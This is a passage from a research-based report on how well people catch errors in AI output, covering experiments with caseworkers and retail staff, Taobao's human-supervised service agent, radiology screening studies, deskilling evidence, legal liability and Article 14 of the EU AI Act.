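Caseworkers and customer service workers both apply written rules to individual circumstances. A SNAP client's age or disability may affect whether they can deduct travel costs, much as a customer's refund may depend on whether the item arrived damaged. Caseworkers found such questions especially difficult. On the four questions that depended on the client's details, they answered correctly 33% of the time without an AI suggestion and 7% of the time with a wrong one.

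But caseworkers may have to advise on a dozen or more programmes, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. A service worker who handles one shop's returns all day should know the rules better. The results for easy questions may therefore be the closest guide to routine support, but they are the least certain.

The test also lacked some of the difficulties of support work. Participants answered one question at a time, while a service worker may handle several chats at once. Mistakes had no real consequences, as in the radiology experiments. More than a third of participants failed a demanding attention check partway through, although their scores weren't significantly lower than those of participants who passed.

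### Accountability for checking

The caseworkers often had to know a rule to recognise a wrong suggestion. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), removed that need by giving participants the correct information before showing them the AI's output, so anyone who compared the two could find the error.

The paper reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined themselves in office and customer service jobs. In one experiment, all 160 participants worked in retail. The researchers told some participants that they had to verify the AI's output thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. They told others that a basic check was enough and that nobody would review the result.

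In the first experiment, participants approved or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. One post falsely stated that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another offered free shipping on all orders instead of only those over $50. Some of the later experiments were closer to customer support. In one, the AI left a missing charger out of a refund request. In another, it drafted a letter that blamed a television fault on the customer's home power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect covered by the warranty.

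Le and Kunz define AI complacency as intentionally neglecting to check AI output. In all six experiments, participants who felt less accountable for checking had higher complacency scores. Complacency was 0.14 to 0.32 points higher for each point lower they scored on felt accountability. Among the retail workers, the difference was 0.20 points. Neither their experience nor their readiness to use AI made a significant difference to complacency.

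Complacency was in turn linked to accepting false output. In the first three experiments, each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a false statement by 1.4 to 1.75. In the experiment with four posts, complacency had no significant effect on whether participants accepted the two accurate ones.

Multiplying the two links gives a fairly small effect. A one-point fall in felt accountability raises the odds of accepting false output by about 10% to 17% through complacency. If half of participants would have accepted the output anyway, the share would rise to between 52% and 54%. The instructions in the third experiment changed felt accountability by 2.8 points, and a fall of that size would raise the share to about 57%.

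Even these estimates may not measure the effect of accountability. The analysis uses participants' ratings of how accountable they felt rather than the instructions researchers randomly gave them. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever their instructions. In the first three experiments, felt accountability had no significant link to accepting false output apart from an indirect link through complacency. The results also give odds but not the share of participants who accepted each error, so they don't provide a catch rate.

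In a summary for a service research website, Kunz and Le say the primary driver of complacency is a lack of accountability for monitoring, not overconfidence in AI. The paper's results are less clear. The last three experiments also measured over-reliance, which the researchers define as deferring to the AI because of its supposed expertise. In two of them, complacency differed more with a one-point difference in over-reliance (0.29 and 0.32 points) than with a one-point difference in felt accountability (0.17 and 0.13 points).

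### Workload and responsibility

Le and Kunz used the refund request with the missing charger to test the effect of workload. They told half the participants that several other urgent tasks were waiting, and the other half that they had only a few requests to process. They also varied the task's complexity by presenting the five-step refund procedure either in detail or in simplified form.

| Conditions | Rise in complacency for each one-point fall in felt accountability |
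|---|---|
| Simple task, light workload | 0.14 |
| Simple task, heavy workload | 0.00 |
| Complex task, light workload | 0.12 |
| Complex task, heavy workload | 0.37 |

Only the last of these was statistically significant. A heavy workload therefore seemed to strengthen the link between low accountability and complacency only when the task was also complex. However, participants only read that they were busy, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of real time pressure or fatigue.

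Two other experiments varied how responsibility was arranged. In a clinic scheduling task, complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's output if their work depended on a team, but not if they worked independently. Le and Kunz suggest that people in teams expect someone else to find any mistakes.

In the warranty experiment, the researchers told some participants that they would be judged on following the company's procedure, and others that they would be judged on results such as customer satisfaction. More complacent participants tended to trust wrong output more when they were judged on procedure, but the link was not significant when they were judged on results. A company may therefore gain little from merely requiring staff to tick a box confirming that they have read each draft.

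### Field studies of AI-drafted replies

Studies in working support departments are more realistic and cover far more conversations, but they measure what companies usually track, such as speed and customer ratings. These measures don't show whether a worker caught a false answer.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 support workers at a large business software company. The company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during chats, which workers could ignore. In the working paper, which became a journal article in 2025, access to the tool increased the number of issues workers resolved per hour by 14% on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by 34%, while the most skilled and experienced improved little.

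The tool may even have lowered the quality of the most skilled workers' conversations, possibly because they sent suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves. But lower quality doesn't show whether any particular suggestion was false.

Workers who followed the AI's suggestions more closely had larger productivity gains, and workers followed them more closely over time. This suggests the advice was useful on average. It doesn't establish that workers learned to spot bad suggestions, because the same trend would appear if they had just become more willing to accept every suggestion.

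*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with the assistant that drafted replies for Taobao's service workers before the site introduced its AI agent. When a chat about an order began, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Workers could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

Workers with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher customer ratings. But the share of customers who returned with the same issue within three days didn't change significantly, so it's unclear whether the assistant helped solve more problems.

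The assistant also led customers to send shorter messages and upload fewer pictures. This may have saved them effort, but it could also make a wrong draft harder to notice. For example, if the customer with the cracked coffee machine sends no photograph, the worker has less reason to question a draft that treats the request as an ordinary return.

Among the fifth of workers with the highest customer ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers returned. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these workers' routines, since they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Excessive trust is a less likely cause, because they used the assistant less than other workers and were more sceptical of it.

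Ni and colleagues also describe a field study by Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in which AI suggestions helped workers respond faster, made their messages more empathetic and informative, and improved customers' sentiment. The effects varied with what the customer wanted and whether they had dealt with a chatbot before. Customers may be pleased with a false promise, as Jake Moffatt presumably was with Air Canada's, so their sentiment is a poor test of accuracy.

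None of these outcomes is a catch rate. Repeat contact comes closest, but it depends on both how many drafts are wrong and how many of those workers correct. Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 replies and 400 are wrong. If workers correct 25% of the wrong drafts, they send 300 false answers. If 1,000 drafts are wrong and workers correct 70% of them, they also send 300. The company would expect about the same number of customers to return in both cases, although the second group of workers is much better at catching errors. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to check a sample of the original drafts and compare the wrong ones with what workers sent.

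## Whether taking over a failing conversation repairs it

The Taobao experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* provides the most direct evidence on whether a service worker can repair a chat that an AI agent has mishandled. One of the paper's authors works for Alibaba, which owns Taobao.

### How Taobao supervised its AI agent

The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024. Taobao randomly assigned 302 service workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The agent handled only chats about standard problems with a set procedure, which the company calls "AI-eligible". These chats made up 5.8% of the 680,676 in the data, which also cover the two weeks before the experiment. Workers who supervised the agent still answered all their other chats themselves, and workers in the control group answered both kinds of chat. On average, a worker had about three chats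 open at once.

The agent uses the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asks follow-up questions and proposes a solution from the company's procedures. Two algorithms monitor the chat. One looks for wording that suggests frustration or another negative emotion, and the other checks whether the customer has moved on to a problem the agent can't handle. If either detects a high risk of failure, the system transfers the chat to the supervising worker, who finishes it. The paper calls this an emotional escalation if the cause is the customer's mood and a technical escalation if it is the new problem. Workers can also take over without an alert.

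Neither algorithm checks whether the agent's answers are right. In one chat from the paper, a customer complained about a refund that was about 8% short. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. After the customer kept asking, a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest.

### The effect of the agent overall

The most reliable results compare all the workers who had the AI agent with all those who didn't, because workers were randomly assigned to the two groups. On AI-eligible chats, the agent shortened the average chat by about 15% and lowered the average rating by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

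The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The paper concludes that the agent had little effect on repeat contact, but a small increase is quite possible.

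The experiment had no group of customers who dealt with an unsupervised agent, so it can't show how much worse the failing chats would have gone if nobody had taken over. It can only show whether the agent and its supervisor together did as well as a person who handled the chat from the start.

### Four kinds of supervised chat

The researchers divided 11,069 supervised chats into four groups by whether a worker took over and why. They matched each chat with a similar one that a control-group worker had handled alone. The table shows how each group differed from its matched chats.

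| Supervised chats | Number | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 (44.1%) | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 (8.6%) | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Takeover by the worker's own choice | 1,362 (12.3%) | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

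The paper gives the changes in duration as 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5% longer and 64.6% shorter. These figures are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of duration, which are close to percentage changes only when the change is small, so the table converts them to actual percentage changes.

After a technical escalation, customers were about as satisfied as if a person had helped them throughout. The estimated difference in ratings was almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.17 points. Workers could make up for the AI agent's limits, although the chat took longer.

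Emotional escalations went worst. Takeovers that workers chose to make seem to have gone better. Repeat contact differed by 9.2 points between the two groups, well outside the margin of error of about 5.5. But the 0.40-point difference in ratings could be due to chance, partly because only about one customer in six left a rating.

Chats without a takeover also had much lower ratings than their matches. The paper attributes this to the agent's communication style, since these customers didn't return more often. Weighted by group size, these chats account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Most of the fall would have remained even if workers had completely repaired every emotional escalation.

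Nobody checked the agent's answers against the correct ones, so none of these results is a catch rate. Customers came back after 43% of all the chats in the data, including those that people handled alone, so many must have returned for reasons other than a wrong answer from the agent. If the customer with the short refund had accepted the agent's reply, the chat would have been in the group without a takeover and might never have led to a second contact.

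### What matching cannot rule out

Taobao randomised workers rather than escalations, so the researchers had to use matching to make the four groups comparable with chats from the control group. They matched chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and a language model's scores for the emotion and urgency of the customer's first message.

But the customers who later became frustrated started no angrier than the others. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), first messages averaged 1.73 in chats that became emotional escalations and 1.84 in those that became technical ones. Matching on the first message therefore couldn't identify similar customers in the control group.

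Suppose 100 of 1,000 customers want refunds that the rules forbid, and their first messages don't reveal this. They get angry and give a rating of 1 whoever answers them, while the other 900 give a 4. The sentiment algorithm flags the 100 angry customers. Their matches in the control group include both kinds of customer, so they give an average rating of 3.7. The comparison would show a 2.7-point drop even if neither the agent nor the takeover had done any harm.

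The same problem makes the result for technical escalations more convincing. These chats probably included harder problems than their matches did, yet customers rated them about the same. Chats without a takeover may have been easier than their matches, because the algorithms and workers had already removed many of the difficult ones. The agent may therefore have lowered ratings by more than 0.86 points on problems of equal difficulty.

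Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save. That could explain the lower rate of repeat contact after these takeovers, whether or not the workers stepped in early.

### Early and late takeovers

The paper's own explanation is timing. Technical escalations and the takeovers that workers chose to make came fairly early, while customers were only moderately annoyed. Emotional escalations came later. The paper's averages imply that the customer and the agent had exchanged about seven rounds of messages before an emotional escalation, compared with three or four before the other takeovers.

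The delay is partly a result of how the trigger works, because an algorithm that looks for frustration can't raise an alert until the customer has expressed some. Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck that companies should tune such algorithms to catch negative emotions before the chat becomes unrecoverable. That may be difficult, since Atreya and colleagues found that the language model in the NatWest test was unreliable at rating customers' frustration.

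More sensitive alerts would also interrupt chats that the agent could have finished, and they might not help, because angry customers may have problems that are hard to solve at any stage. Taobao could test this by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an alert and comparing all the chats under each setting, including those without a takeover.

### Whether workers gave up on angry customers

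The researchers also used a language model to score the messages workers sent after taking over. In a sample of 500 chats, its scores matched those of two research assistants at least 92% of the time.

| After the takeover | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
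| Worker's share of the whole chat's rounds | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

The paper interprets these differences as learned helplessness, a state in which people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. On this account, workers see an angry customer as a lost cause and save their effort for other chats.

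Some measures are weak evidence of lower effort. The worker's share of the rounds is much smaller in emotional escalations mainly because the agent had used more rounds before the takeover. Workers took part in 5.1 rounds after emotional escalations and 5.5 after technical ones, and the margins of error overlap. The margins also overlap for the one-second difference in reply times. The lower number of messages and the lower scores for proactivity and solutions are clearer evidence.

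A simpler explanation is that emotional escalations were harder or left workers with less to do. The averages in the table don't account for the type of problem, and 58% of emotional escalations were about payments, compared with 41% of technical ones. When a customer has already answered several rounds of questions, the worker has fewer left to ask. If the rules forbid what the customer wants, the worker has fewer solutions to offer. The researchers had also told the language model to give low scores when a very short chat contained little evidence, so brevity alone could have lowered the scores.

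The customer's problem can limit what a worker achieves. In Zhang and Narayandas's field study of AI-suggested replies, the mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved even though they got faster replies, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. Many of the complaints came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems, that workers couldn't fix from a chat window. Fast replies could even backfire after a chatbot had failed, because customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. A slower reply therefore doesn't always mean that the worker handled the conversation worse.

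Pay may also have influenced the Taobao workers. The paper describes a quality bonus for chats the agent couldn't handle, but only payment by volume for AI-eligible chats. If good ratings on the agent's chats earned workers nothing extra, they had a reason to concentrate on their other customers. This incentive would apply to every takeover, though it could matter most when a conversation needed the most work to repair.

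Workers wrote less and took less initiative after emotional escalations, but the reason is unclear from the data. If learned helplessness is the cause, a worker's effort should decline as failed takeovers accumulate. Comparing each worker's earlier and later takeovers would test that better than comparing different kinds of chat. The two explanations can both be true. Lu told Tuck that an angry customer is hard to win back and that workers put in less effort because they know it.

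### A takeover that did not depend on failure

A debt collection experiment avoids the selection problem, because people took over whether or not the AI was failing. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses AI and human callers. The lender took a random sample of overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). It assigned half to AI callers for the first five days and then to people, and the other half to people from the start.

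By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue balance than human callers, adjusted for when the money arrived. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first spoken to the AI were also one to two points more likely to miss the due date of each later payment.

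The takeover therefore repaired most, but not all, of the damage. Poor human calls, such as those by inexperienced staff, reduced repayments for only a few days, so something about the first contact with AI may have had a lasting effect. The result may not apply to customer service, because a borrower avoiding a debt collector wants something very different from a customer asking for help.

Choi and colleagues also found that a better AI can make the people who take over look worse. After upgrades in 2021, the AI collected 3 points more in the first five days, and the human callers who followed collected 3 points less on day six because the easy cases were already gone. The total collected was about the same.

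The same could happen with newer customer service agents. They should fail less often than the one Taobao tested in 2024, but the chats they still pass to humans may be harder. No field experiment appears to have tested takeovers with a newer model, so they may now work better or worse than the Taobao results suggest.

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Taobao's workers supervised the agent while handling other chats. The paper discusses an alternative in which some workers only supervise. These workers might notice a customer's frustration sooner and be more willing to step in. But they would spend their days with customers the agent had already annoyed, and could lose touch with ordinary customer problems. Lu told Tuck that they would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

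Mixed roles had a benefit that specialists might not provide. On chats that the agent never touched, ratings rose by 0.09 points and length fell by 1.8%. Workers with the agent also switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent six fewer seconds away from each one, out of an average of about 213. The paper suggests that the agent freed their attention for customers who needed a person. Workers were randomly assigned, so the improvement is well supported, but six seconds seems a small change to explain all of it. The quality bonus on these chats could be another reason.

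This small gain applied to 94% of the chats and the fall of 0.41 points to only 6%, so the average rating over all chats didn't fall. If both effects stayed the same size, the losses would outweigh the gains once the agent handled more than about 18% of chats. The gain might grow as the agent took over more of the work, but each worker would also have to watch more chats.

The experiment had no specialist supervisors, so it did not test the case for them. It also lasted only 17 days, which is too short to show whether constant exposure to angry customers wears workers down. Taobao gave the agent to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, which left no control group for a longer comparison.

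## How workload, rare errors, lost practice and unclear responsibility weaken review

Most experiments on human review are short, but a reviewer in a permanent job may see hundreds or thousands of correct outputs between errors, usually with a queue waiting. Over months or years, they may also get less practice doing the work without the model.

### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested this by asking volunteers to search for a target on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to Kunar (2022) in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

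People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare because they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Eye-tracking shows that they also more often fail to look directly at the target. Later experiments still found the extra misses after removing mistaken key presses, which Fleck and Mitroff had offered as a simpler explanation. As Kunar describes it, people get used to pressing the "no target" key and press it by mistake.

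In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the same thing happens to radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a Boston hospital's normal screening work under invented names. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 planted mammograms in one session of about three hours.

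In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). In the session, where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12% on average. Of the 15 cancers missed earlier, seven were found by all six radiologists and the rest by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. In the session, the radiologists knew that recalling a healthy woman would have no consequences, which may have made them more willing to do it. Evans and colleagues think motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

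*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar gap in Sweden. Radiologists who read the study's 758 mammograms in routine screening recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. Years later, other radiologists read the same mammograms without AI, as a single set in which half of the women had cancer. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy women.

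A screening programme couldn't work at the second pair of rates. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, radiologists would find about 12 more cancers than at the first pair, but they would also recall about 3,100 more healthy women. Reluctance to recall women is therefore partly a sensible response to how rare cancer is. Stopping the search too soon is harder to defend, because the radiologist may never look at a cancer they would have recognised.

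Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because rarity affects them all in the same way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies whatever answer most people give, even if it is wrong.

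Screening programmes with double reading avoid this by letting either reader send a case to the consensus conference. If two independent readers each missed 51% of cancers, both would miss only about 26% (0.51 × 0.51). The real figure would be higher because both readers tend to miss the same subtle cancers.

### One cancer in 7,745 scans

In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged "normal", or one in 7,745. A radiologist who read 5,000 such examinations a year would find a cancer about every 18 months. Even if radiologists missed as many cancers as they found, that radiologist would come across one only about every nine months.

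The experiments with radiologists didn't test anything this rare. The closest evidence comes from a game in which players search luggage for banned items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The cancers that radiologists found among PRAIM's "normal" examinations were more than ten times rarer than that 0.15% threshold. But the players weren't radiologists, and they may have found the rarest items less familiar as well as less expected.

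Service workers usually see errors far more often. About one in ten replies from the financial chatbot that Wu and colleagues reviewed was wrong, so someone checking 50 replies a day would see about five errors. Errors will become rarer if chatbots improve.

### When a better model gets less scrutiny

When a model improves, its reviewers see errors less often and may miss a larger share of them. The remaining errors can also be harder to recognise. In the lung pathology trial, for example, the model's few mistakes were on cases the pathologists also found difficult.

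Reviewers also have less reason to make an effort when errors are rare. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or study the application. Studying it always leads to the right decision but takes effort. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts C from that, the recruiter studies the application only when the recommendation's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

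Suppose C is 0.1. If a recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter studies the application and gets it right. If a better AI cuts that chance to 8%, the recruiter follows the recommendation and is wrong 8% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter is acting rationally. Dell'Acqua expects the same tension when effort makes people more accurate but not perfect.

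Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They judged applicants' mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check against test scores. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three versions, and they knew how good their version was. Those with better AI spent less time on the applications and were less accurate than those with worse AI. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

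Other experiments haven't found this pattern. The caseworkers who answered questions about food benefits did better with more accurate chatbots, although the gains levelled off. In *Bias in the Loop*, the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions didn't meaningfully affect participants' performance.

A better model can leave fewer uncaught errors even if reviewers become much less vigilant. If a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers catch half, 250 remain. If a new version makes 100 errors and reviewers catch only 10%, 90 remain. But a company that assumed its reviewers still caught half would expect only 50.

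### Time pressure and false alarms

Radiologists may miss more when they have to read faster. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The experiment was small and didn't involve AI, so it can't show how much time pressure lowers the share of AI errors that reviewers catch.

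Making a correction also takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* reports that participants corrected fewer errors when they had to type the right value as well as flag the wrong one. Radiologists using the Singapore reporting system likewise have to type in any finding the software missed.

False alarms add to the workload, even when the software seems accurate. Practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics give the example of software that looks for unexpected blood clots in the lungs, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 3% of patients have a clot, the software flags about 77 of every 1,000 scans, and 49 of those are false alarms. Radiologists have to check all 77 to confirm 28 clots.

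The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40% to 50% of alerts for brain bleeds are false in emergency departments where few patients have a bleed. Fewer than 2% of scans without an alert contain a bleed. The meta-analysis describes the false alarms as manageable because the alerts direct radiologists to a smaller group of scans and don't decide treatment by themselves. But radiologists who learn these odds from experience may come to doubt the alerts and assume that scans without one are clear. That would make them more likely to reject a correct alert and to overlook a bleed that the software missed.

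Misleading computer marks can also do more harm when targets are rare than when they are common, as in an experiment by Drew and colleagues that Kunar describes.

### Lost practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) argued that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while eroding the skill they need to deal with it, according to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026).

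The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that detection fell among most of them.

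The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but lost skill may not be the cause. The study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. Detection could have changed with the season or for other reasons unrelated to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gives a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors may also have kept their skills but searched less carefully when the software was off.

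A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

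| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After statistical adjustment, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software but did not clearly keep the gain.

The trial is reassuring but not conclusive. It had no control group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The software hadn't helped the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a modest loss is possible.

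Training with AI might even help new doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies, but this retrospective study included only six doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one, so there is little evidence about radiology. If radiologists lose skill, comparing their catch rate with what they currently find unaided could hide the loss, because both would fall. A hospital would need to compare their unaided performance now with their performance before they started using the software.

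### Klarna's return to human support

Companies can also lose experience by employing fewer people. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%.

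In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always speak to a person. He said the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. It began with a small pilot of remote workers and kept its AI assistant. Later that year, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

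Klarna didn't publish the assistant's error rate or how often staff corrected it, so its change of course isn't evidence that human review failed. The fall in repeat inquiries doesn't show that the answers were right, either. Still, a company that cuts its support staff and later wants more human review has to train new people, who may have fewer routine chats to learn from.

### Responsibility without control

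Reviewers may get the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator nearest a failure to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control of the plane.

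A radiologist could be in a similar position if the hospital chooses the software and sets the workload, then holds the radiologist responsible for missing one cancer among thousands of examinations tagged "normal". But the law doesn't always blame an individual. The Air Canada ruling held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use, and can shift responsibility from the officials who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. He wants agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

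People may check more carefully when they know they are responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, asked students to do a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. Le and Kunz also found that people who felt more accountable for checking were less complacent.

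Accountability gives reviewers a reason to make an effort, but they also need enough time, information and authority to change the result. A customer service worker who is responsible for every draft but has only 30 seconds to check each one may be unable to do the job properly.

Responsibility can also become unclear when the person and the software are each supposed to catch what the other misses. Kunar describes research by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people examined less of an image if they knew computer marks would appear afterwards. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed, while a hospital using such a system would count on their first look to be thorough.

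### How mock jurors judge radiologists

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to imagine they were jurors in a malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the researchers randomly varied what the AI had found. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

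Radiologists who expect jurors to think this way have a reason to accept alerts they believe are false. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected more than half of the alerts they saw. If a woman was later found to have cancer, her lawyer could cite a rejected alert as evidence that the radiologist had ignored a warning. Accepting every alert would reduce this legal risk but send more healthy women for further discussion or tests.

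Mock jurors were also more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake, which gives radiologists less reason to look for what the AI has missed. Fear of blame could therefore lead radiologists to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. Real juries might behave differently, because they hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding. In the brain-bleed case, participants who knew how often the AI's alerts were false were less likely to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it.

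### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include most radiology software, because the category covers AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Ordinary customer service chatbots aren't normally in this category, but the Act generally requires companies to make clear that customers are dealing with AI.

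Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

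Requiring that reviewers have authority should help those who notice an error but don't feel free to overrule the model. Making them aware of automation bias may help less, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions couldn't prevent it. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or limit how many cases a person may review in a day. A hospital could therefore teach its radiologists about automation bias and still give them too little time to find the software's mistakes.

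An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

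## Stronger review, or no review for some cases

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight but leaves organisations to work out how to achieve it. Lu recommends that humans take over failing chats earlier, and researchers have tested other changes that might help reviewers catch more errors. A competing proposal is to let the model decide alone in cases where human review adds too little.

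### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Radiologists who record their own reading before seeing the AI's output have an independent answer to compare with it. This should help them catch a larger share of the AI's errors on cases they can read correctly unaided.

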